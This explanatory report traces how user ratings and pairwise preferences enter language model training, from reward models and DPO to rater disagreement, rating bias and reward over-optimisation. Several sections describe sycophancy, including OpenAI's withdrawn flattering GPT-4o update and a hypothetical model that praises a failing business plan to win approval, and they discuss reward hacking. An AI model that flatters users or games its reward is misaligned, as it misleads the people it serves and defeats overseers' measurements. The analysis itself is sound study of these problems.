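# How user preference signals enter the training of commercial language models

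## Where can a user's opinion enter a model's training?

Companies that sell chatbots and coding assistants record how people react to them. A user might click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, pick the better of two answers shown side by side, keep or delete a suggested edit, come back the next day, or cancel the subscription. On LM Arena, a public website originally called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two anonymous models, and the site ranks the models by those votes. A *user signal* is any such record of what a user liked, whether the user stated a judgement or only acted in a way that suggests one.

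Developers act on these signals, and the results affect everyone who uses the model, including people who never rated anything. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies build these models in stages, and the stage at which a user's opinion enters largely determines how strongly it affects the finished model and how much of it is preserved.

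### From raw text to a released model

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and has it repeatedly guess the next word. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that plausible words such as "right", "around" or "back" become more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently answer questions.

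Users' opinions are already scattered through the pretraining data. OpenAI trains on public forums and blogs, among other sources, so the data may well include a forum post complaining that chatbots ramble. But the model is trained to predict that post like any other text, and nothing marks it as a judgment of a particular answer.

A user's opinion can enter during *post-training*, which shapes the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI described its procedure for ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), a post it wrote after withdrawing an update that flattered users. Post-training begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt and a set of *reward signals* rates them. Developers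 then update the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This step needs only a person or program to score the model's responses, so nobody has to write an ideal one.

OpenAI uses several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour, and every signal "has its quirks".

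The resulting candidate model still has to pass review. Staff first run *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treat the scores as a stand-in for usefulness. Experienced model designers also talk to the candidate in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release; in the spring of 2025, the ones that could do so dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. Models near the frontier get extra tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The last step is an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in a small group, then decides whether to release the model.

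OpenAI repeats the whole sequence often. GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received five major updates in the year after its launch, each with fresh post-training. Engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model. Some of these details have probably changed, because in the same post OpenAI promised an additional opt-in test phase before launches and said that problems with personality or honesty could block future releases.

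### One complaint, followed through

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks how long to boil an egg, gets six paragraphs, clicks thumbs-down and types "way too long". OpenAI's posts show that a reaction like hers can enter a model's training in three ways: as a reward, as evidence in a release decision, and as a reason for staff to change their goals.

When a user's click serves as a reward, it helps change the model's weights. The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included an additional reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Developers commonly train a separate *reward model* on many such judgements so that it can score new answers no user has seen. One click has almost no effect, but if thousands of people dislike wordy answers to simple questions, those answers score lower during reinforcement learning and the model produces fewer of them. Any comment the user typed may be lost,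 and a thumbs-down alone doesn't show why she disliked the answer. If she had asked how to boil an egg, it could mean that the answer was too long or that the egg came out hard.

How much her view counts depends on the other signals. OpenAI has not published the formula it uses, but the simplest version of "relative weighting" is a weighted sum:

reward = (weight on correctness × correctness score) + (weight on approval × approval score)

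In an example with invented scores, a long answer that covers altitude and egg size scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a short answer scores 0.8 and 0.7. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval has a weight of 0.2, the long answer wins by 0.80 to 0.78, and training makes it more likely. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the short answer wins by 0.76 to 0.70. Users' opinions are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of weights determines whether the complaint has any effect.

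A user's thumbs-down can instead count in an A/B test. If she is in the group that received the candidate model, her rating raises the candidate's share of bad ratings, and if that share is high enough, the company keeps the older version. Her rating helps decide which finished model the public gets, but it doesn't change any weights. This conveys much less information than reward does, because a choice between two candidates carries at most one bit, however many users took part, and a choice among eight carries at most three. Reinforcement learning applies a score to answer after answer throughout training. Still, a release decision can matter a good deal when the candidates differ a lot. In April 2025, some expert testers felt that the new GPT‑4o was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the test liked it.

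User opinion can also enter more slowly, through staff decisions. A product team might read complaints that answers are too long, agree, and make brevity a target for the next version. That target can then affect almost any part of the process. Engineers might commission shorter example answers for fine-tuning, add a length test to the offline evaluations, or introduce a reward signal for concision. OpenAI set a target of this kind in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the withdrawn update, which said the company would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The statement did not specify a reward or a test, and staff still had to decide how to measure long-term satisfaction.

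This route is the most likely to preserve the content of the complaint, because a person can read "way too long" and see that the user wanted the boiling time first, and perhaps the rest afterwards. That person's own preferences can also have the most influence here. A manager who already thinks the model's answers are too long will find the complaint very persuasive.

These routes can overlap, and a test that relies on the same kind of evidence as the reward is a poor check on that reward. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs data as a reward in training, and thumbs data was also among the figures it looks at in its A/B tests. If people click thumbs-up on responses that are bad for them, training pushes the model towards such responses, and the thumbs-ups in the A/B test then look like evidence that users are pleased.

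### Noise, bias, selection pressure and goals

*Noise* is random error. The egg user may have clicked thumbs-down because she was late for work or her finger slipped. Such errors go in both directions, so they average out as clicks accumulate. *Bias* is systematic error, and more data does not remove it.

A hypothetical case shows the difference between noise and bias. Suppose 100,000 people read a long answer and 20% of them dislike it. If 5% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down and only 1% of the others click thumbs-up, the company receives 1,000 thumbs-down and 800 thumbs-up, so 56% of the ratings are negative. With only 18 clicks, noise would typically shift that percentage by about 12 points either way, while with 1,800 clicks it typically shifts it by little more than one point. But the extra clicks don't bring the percentage closer to 20%, the true share of readers who dislike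 the answer. A company with hundreds of millions of users therefore has little trouble with noise in its overall figures, but a very large sample doesn't remove bias and can make a biased number look trustworthy.

*Selection pressure* is the tendency of a training or release process to favour some model behaviours over others, whether or not anyone intends it. If brief answers get better ratings, reinforcement learning and A/B tests that use those ratings will both favour brevity. Any bias in the ratings also influences which behaviours the process favours.

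A model's goal, in the sense that matters for training, is what its behaviour tends to bring about across situations, including those no one rated. This definition leaves open whether the model wants or is aware of anything. After many complaints like the one about the egg, two models might both give the boiling time in a single line. One is simply brief, while the other tends to win approval by whatever means work, so it gives cooks short answers, gives people who enjoy detail long ones, and praises a business plan that is going to fail. Their answers about eggs would look the same, and they would differ only in situations no one rated or where the answer that wins approval is not a good one. Evidence that ratings changed a model's style is therefore weak evidence about its goal.

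### Whose conversations are eligible

A user's reaction can enter training only if the company's own rules permit it. The rules described here are OpenAI's; Anthropic, Google and Meta each set their own. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company generally uses individuals' data for training unless they opt out, and organisations' data only if they opt in. The details below come from that page and OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

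| Where the conversation takes place | Does OpenAI allow itself to train on it by default? | What changes the default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro, personal account | Yes | Switching off "Improve the model for everyone", or a request through the privacy portal |
| Temporary Chat | No | Saving the chat, which makes it an ordinary one |
| Codex, the coding assistant, for individuals | Yes, for tasks | The same opt-out for tasks; a separate setting for the surrounding code environment |
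| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No | The organisation opts in, where OpenAI offers that |
| API, through which developers build on the models | No | The organisation opts in |

An opt-out applies only to new conversations. For a linked teenager's account, a parent or guardian may control the setting. API customers can choose to share feedback, evaluation data or whole inputs and outputs, for a single project or the entire organisation. OpenAI says it uses this material to measure quality as well as to inform training.

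If an individual user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. For example, someone who discusses a divorce over forty messages and then rates one reply makes all forty eligible for training. Users who care about privacy therefore have a reason not to rate replies.

The opt-out also seems to cover less than a user might assume. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) separates *content*, meaning prompts and uploads, from *usage data*, which includes the features people use, the actions they take and when they submit feedback. Users can opt out of training on their content, but usage data falls under a general permission to improve and develop the services. A person who has switched training off can therefore probably still count in an A/B test or a usage statistic, and so influence which model OpenAI releases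 even though their content isn't used to train it. OpenAI does not say this explicitly; it is an inference from how the policy divides the categories.

Users disagree about whether the switch always stays where they set it. In September 2026, some people on the forum Hacker News reported finding it back on after they had turned it off, while others, several of them in the EU, said theirs had never changed. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a critical blog post on the episode, found no evidence of intent. OpenAI replied that it respects opt-outs, and that either the switch or the portal request is enough. The forum posts are self-reports from a thread that attracted people with the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

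OpenAI can also change which sessions it uses for training, as it did in autumn 2026. Daybreak Blue is its access programme for vetted security specialists. Individual members must turn on stricter account protection, which automatically switches off training, so their sessions had been excluded, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026). On 30 October OpenAI told members by email that from 29 November it would use sessions on personal accounts even if training was switched off, to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. Business customers were exempt. Such sessions can contain unrepaired flaws in other companies' products, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), and members protested at once. OpenAI then promised a separate opt-out, which had not appeared by 4 November, according to AI Founders'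 *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). The help page on data controls states the exception but does not describe how to opt out of it.

OpenAI updated two other documents that month, but neither affects whose chats are eligible for training. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain no rule about training on users' content. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, now prohibit anyone from supplying labels, scores, rankings or corrections based on its models to train a competing one, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A rival that gathers ratings of ChatGPT's answers therefore may not train on them, although OpenAI may learn from its own users' ratings.

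### Who gets represented

These rules skew the data toward consumer accounts. A student on a free account contributes by default, while a lawyer whose firm pays for ChatGPT Enterprise, or a patient using a hospital's assistant that runs on the API, contributes only if the organisation has opted in. If people want terser or more cautious answers at work than at home, a reward built from consumer reactions will understate that preference. The size of the distortion depends on how much the groups differ and how many organisations choose to share, neither of which can be inferred from the defaults alone.

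Personal-account users who opt out contribute almost nothing to training. OpenAI receives only the conversations they felt strongly enough to give feedback on, so its data on this group covers their best and worst experiences. Temporary chats are missing too. People presumably use that mode more often for health, money or relationships, where a pleasing answer can easily differ from a good one.

Paid annotators also judge models' answers. OpenAI may send selected content to outside service providers for labelling, and a limited number of staff and contractors may read conversations to improve the models, unless the user has opted out. Annotators may be more consistent than users, but they have to guess what the user wanted. For example, an annotator might mark an answer about cooking eggs as too long when the cook wanted the detail.

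Some people affected by a model leave no signal. A colleague who receives an email drafted by ChatGPT cannot rate the response, and neither can a tenant whose landlord asked ChatGPT for advice. Their interests influence the model only if the developer accounts for them in other ways, such as through the Model Spec or a safety evaluation.

Even a perfectly representative sample of users would have conflicting preferences. If, hypothetically, 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, a default that follows the majority disappoints the other 40%. In 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI acknowledged that one default could not capture every preference. It proposed letting users choose among several personalities and looking for broader, more "democratic" ways of collecting feedback. A choice of personalities would let people who like long answers get them, but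 it would help much less with questions that the model should answer the same way for everyone, such as whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol.

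## How does a choice between two answers become a reward?

When a user picks the better of two answers, the company gets a record of the prompt, both answers and the user's choice. Reinforcement learning requires a number for every new answer the model writes, including answers nobody has compared. The method for turning choices into these numbers predates ChatGPT. Researchers developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and collecting the human choices was cheap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) puts 5,000 labels at roughly five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

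### From votes to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early example, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. The researchers started with prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface, plus some that contractors had written. The model produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 *pairwise preferences*, each a judgment that one answer is better than another. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

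The reward model, which predicts such choices, is itself a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took the fine-tuned assistant, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. Nobody supplies the correct value of r. Training relies instead on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, which links two scores to the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

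P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores 0.85 more than B, it gives 70%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change these percentages. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a *loss*, a number that is large when the reward model predicts badly:

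loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 70 choose A. A reward model that scores the answers equally has an average loss of 0.69. If it scores A 0.85 higher than B, the loss falls to 0.61, its lowest possible value. A gap of 3 predicts that 95% will choose A, and the loss rises to 0.95 because the model gave only a 5% chance to the answer that 30 people chose. Training therefore moves the gap towards the value that matches the actual split.

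There are rarely 100 votes on the same pair. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, for cost reasons. The reward model can still arrive at about 70%, because it uses the same weights for every pair. If seven out of ten contractors prefer the plainer answer across many similar questions about cooking, the score gap between plain and ornate cooking answers settles near 0.85. Because the weights are shared, preferences between answers about eggs also affect how the model scores answers about rice.

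The gap between the two rewards reflects how one-sided the vote was, not how much anyone cared. If 95% of people mildly prefer a tidier layout, the gap is 2.9. If people split 60–40 over which of two answers gives safer advice about a medicine, the gap is 0.4, even if the 60% think the other answer could hurt someone. Some researchers ask raters how much better the winner was, but the basic formula doesn't use that information.

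### Training the assistant against the scores

Once the reward model exists, people can step back. Ouyang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on some 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels, with the reward model scoring the assistant's answers. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every answer and grows as those probabilities move apart. The assistant is trained to maximise

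average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write out what a perfect optimiser would produce: each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), with everything rescaled to add up to one.

A prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, shows what λ does. If the starting model gives both equally often and 70% of raters prefer A, training with λ at 1 produces a model that gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. With λ at 0.5, the model gives A 84% of the time, and with λ at 0.1, more than 99.9%. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction. When the penalty is weak, a moderate majority among raters is enough to make the model give A almost every time, so the 30% who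 preferred B rarely see that answer.

### Doing without a reward model

The same formula can be run backwards. If the ideal assistant's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off the probabilities. Up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, the reward an assistant implicitly gives an answer is

implied r(answer) = λ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

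An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely than it used to be. Rafailov and colleagues substituted this implied reward for r in the Bradley–Terry loss. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the assistant directly from the recorded choices. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as they come to match the person's choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

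In the original experiments on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the standard method. It is also much simpler to run, because the assistant doesn't have to write new answers during training. But a company that works with user signals loses the advantages of a separate reward model, which can score answers that nobody has compared and whose output can be added to a weighted sum with scores for correctness or safety. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of pairs, so whatever influenced the people who judged those pairs directly affects the assistant's weights.

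### Paid raters and product users

This mathematics is the same whoever makes the choice, but the quality of the data depends on who does. The InstructGPT raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI selected them with a screening test, trained them, gave them written guidelines and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Under the guidelines, they had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore correctly prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation.

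Other projects ask for something closer to a user's reaction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and told to rely solely on their own opinion. Someone comparing two answers in ChatGPT gets no guidelines. The entries for product users below are generalisations about ordinary use.

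| | Paid rater | Product user |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Guidelines, training, sometimes a screening test | None; "better" means whatever the user takes it to mean |
| Time | Paid to read every answer | Usually wants to get on with the task |
| Expertise | Chosen by the company; can be a specialist | Knows why the question was asked, often not the right answer |
| Stakes | Can lose the work if labels look careless or odd | Has to live with the answer, but often finds out later whether it was good |

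Whether hired raters or users are the better source depends on the question. A specialist with an hour to spare will catch errors in a proof or a piece of code that a hurried user misses. Over half of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection, come from people recruited for their knowledge of science, programming or particular languages. But the person sending a condolence letter knows things that no contractor can. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own data, which came from raters who had not written the prompts.

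Even with guidelines, raters may judge different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) Two such raters can each be consistent and still disagree, and a reward model trained on both raters' choices will learn some average of their two standards.

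### How often do people agree?

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had produced no training data and had not passed the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Random choices would agree half the time, so both figures are well short of consensus. The reward model predicted the choices of the raters who produced its training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters whose comparisons were not in its training data with 69.6%. It therefore predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

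Agreement hasn't obviously improved since, and it varies widely by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher for law and science than for the arts and daily life. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests how models handle emotional conversations, three raters agreed on only 57.6% of choices on average, and one pair of raters agreed 49% of the time, no better than chance. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts.

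If 70% of people prefer A, two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So the low agreement figure for emotional conversations is compatible with a clear majority preference on every pair. The research-report paper treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for models trained on those labels, and its own model reached 65.68%. That bound is probably too low. If every pair were equally contested, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single expert about 83% of the time, because it would have no slips or quirks of its own.

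People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and picked the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They stuck with their choice 74% of the time when they had originally called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, and because of it the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

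That kind of filtering is common, and it makes published agreement figures hard to compare. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.89, which seems far better than any result above. But the team calculated it after removing under-performing raters, outlying labels and samples with high disagreement. This filtering makes the training set cleaner but also removes some of the questions that divide people.

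### Noise narrows the gap, bias can reverse it

Disagreement is a problem for training only if it makes the scores wrong, and that depends on what causes it. Suppose two answers explain how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives the right time in one line, and answer B is vaguer. When people judge the answers on their merits, 70% prefer A, so the reward gap is 0.85.

Now suppose a fifth of the votes are coin flips, from people who clicked without reading. A gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the votes, and the gap shrinks to 0.66. A still wins, but it takes more votes to be sure. A standard approximation for the number required is

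n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the share choosing A. The constants correspond to 5% significance and 80% power: a tie passes for a real difference one time in twenty, and a real lead of this size goes unnoticed one time in five. With clean votes the formula gives about 41, and with the coin flips about 69.

Suppose instead that everyone reads carefully, but B has neat headings and a warm opening line, which raise its perceived score by 1.0. The gap becomes 0.85 − 1.0 = −0.15, and A wins only 46% of votes. With 100 votes, A would still come out ahead about one time in five by chance. With 10,000 it almost never would, so collecting more votes makes the company more certain of the wrong ranking.

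The last column of the table shows how often the ideal trained model would give answer A, based on the earlier two-answer calculation with an invented penalty strength of λ = 0.1.

| | Share choosing A | Reward gap, r(A) − r(B) | Votes needed to settle the winner | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the merits | 70% | 0.85 | 41 | 99.98% |
| A fifth are coin flips | 66% | 0.66 | 69 | 99.87% |
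| B's style adds 1.0 | 46% | −0.15 | about 1,300, and the winner is B | 18% |

The coin flips barely alter the trained model. The style bias, which reduced A's comfortable win among voters to a near-tie, leaves the model giving the worse answer four times out of five. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a general version of this argument about one bias, the preference for being agreed with. It argues that even with a reward model trained on unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, training strengthens the bias because it was already present in the preferences. Real training has limited data and an imperfect optimiser.

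*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that averaging works only if every label is a noisy measurement of the same stable preference. If raters get tired towards the end of a shift and start favouring whatever is shortest, their late labels measure something else, and collecting more of them won't help. A dataset typically holds only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so nobody can tell afterwards which labels came from tired people.

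Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent raters merely add noise. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two public datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random error should mostly have cancelled out, so the inconsistent raters were leaning in a particular direction. The result concerns judgements of harm, where people often have no settled view. The researchers accept that choosing between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one is easier, and that the standard method is probably fine for that task.

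Raters can agree with one another and still be biased. If every voter chose B only for its headings, they would agree perfectly. This also applies when companies replace human raters with language models. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human figure. This could mean that they judge more carefully or that they share the same preferences.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

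Even when the votes are unbiased, the reward model is imperfect because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons. An assistant trained enough to maximise the reward model's score will produce answers that score well for the wrong reasons. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

Measuring this with people would be very expensive, because someone would have to judge the answers again at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true measure of answer quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against the smaller models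 and tracked how the gold model's scores for its answers changed.

They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the assistant's weights alone: it writes n answers, and the small reward model picks its favourite. In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell, and simple formulas described the curve:

- best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)
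- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α is the early rate of improvement per unit of distance, and β governs how fast the improvement decays. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers and gives a true reward of 1.25. Choosing the best of 22,000, a search sixteen times as large, moves d to 3 and lowers the true reward to 1.2. By d = 5 the gain is gone. The reinforcement learning curve also peaks, at d = exp(α/β − 1), but then declines more slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly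 predicted the result of a later search of 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to fit it.

They interpret the two constants as different failures. If the reward model's errors are random, optimisation partly selects answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. True quality still rises, but more slowly than the score, and this slowdown shows up in α. They attribute the eventual decline in quality, and most of β, to answers unlike anything in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model will score length highly, and the assistant can keep lengthening its answers beyond what any rater would have wanted. They had seen this happen in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up.

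Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger assistant had a higher true reward before training and gained less from it, but its true reward began to fall at about the same distance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the best true reward available at a given distance, though the authors warn that this may depend on their settings. Collecting new data looked more promising. If a developer splits training into k rounds and collects new comparisons for a new reward model each time, the authors' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, up to some limit on k that they did not establish. A company with a steady supply of user choices is well placed to do this.

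Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and found the same pattern with all three as training moved the models further from their starting point.

The most detailed later test of how reward improves with more preference data is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from LM Arena. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from one million comparisons to two million would raise it by only about 2.5%. They also derive that the KL divergence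 a developer can safely permit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies only a little more optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues then made the labels noisy, so that 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's preference. The trend held, though the fit was slightly looser. That agrees with the egg example, in which coin flips took votes from the winner without changing the result. But the flips in their experiment were random, and more common where the two answers were close in quality. The experiment did not add a consistent bias, such as a preference for headings.

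*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, takes such results as support for calling reward hacking a structural instability of training against proxies at scale. The experiments show only that a peak exists and roughly where it lies, and a developer who checks answers against an independent standard can stop before reaching it. Neither experiment can show how the curve looks when the labels are wrong, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They define the gold model's score as the truth, so their graph leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. With human votes, the true quality of the answers could start to fall while the reward model is still predicting those votes correctly.

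## What does a thumbs-up or thumbs-down teach a model?

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer. If a cook gives a thumbs-down to six paragraphs about eggs, the company learns that she disliked them but not what she would have preferred. When a user compares two answers to the same question, the question's influence cancels out, but a single rating reflects both the question and the answer. A cheerful reply to "thanks, you've saved my weekend" will probably get more thumbs-ups than a correct reply about an unpaid tax bill, and a reward model trained on those ratings may learn to score cheerful replies higher even though the users' mood caused the difference.

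A reward model can learn from ratings of single answers with little loss of accuracy compared with learning from pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took an open dataset of paired answers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting choices between new pairs than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But every answer in that experiment had a label from an annotator who had seen both options, whereas most answers in a product have no label.

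### Few people click

Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put online in 2022, rated its messages fairly often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports thumbs-ups on about 2.3% of the bot's messages and thumbs-downs on 2.2%, and 31% of users rated something at least once. Programmers using an internal coding assistant at Google gave ratings less often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 of them rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%, which the researchers attribute to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work. On Meta AI, Meta's consumer chatbot, Han and colleagues report that users react with a heart to about 0.1% of messages.

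People who rate answers differ from those who don't. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, recruiting them through social media, AI forums and a paid-survey site. Daily users were somewhat more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could (35%). The survey is small, self-reported and not representative of ChatGPT's users, but a skew towards heavy users is plausible because they receive the most answers to rate.

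Self-selection matters most when a change to the model also changes who clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied with their answers. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the company receives 16 thumbs-ups and 8 thumbs-downs. The company then tries either a warmer tone, which doubles the rate at which satisfied users click but satisfies nobody new, or better answers, which satisfy another 100 people.

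| | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 800 | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Warmer tone | 800 | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Better answers | 900 | 18 | 4 | 82% |

By share of positive ratings, the two changes look almost equally good. The warm model's 80% matches the true share of satisfied users only by coincidence, and an even warmer tone would push the figure above that share. Counting thumbs-downs separately helps, because only the better answers reduce their number. But this check fails if warmth also makes unhappy users less likely to complain. If half of those who would have clicked thumbs-down don't, the warm model gets 4 thumbs-downs, the same as the model with better answers.

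The problem is worse when the company trains the model to raise the chance that an answer gets a thumbs-up. The warmer tone raises that chance from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the better answers raise it only to 1.8%. Training would therefore reward the tone eight times as much as an improvement that halved the number of dissatisfied users.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta ran a similar experiment on real users. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to retention, the share of users who come back. Among new users, a heart ratio ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both react more and return more.

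The team then built a classifier to estimate the probability that a message will receive a heart. They trained it on a million examples from production, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the reply, and a label of 1 if the reply received a heart or 0 if it didn't. A reply that got no reaction therefore counted as a negative example, even though 99.9% of messages get no heart. To give the classifier enough positive examples, the team raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

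The classifier also predicted live results well. The team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on their answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes A/B tests had measured in how often users gave hearts. But it was less reliable at recognising a good answer, because it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

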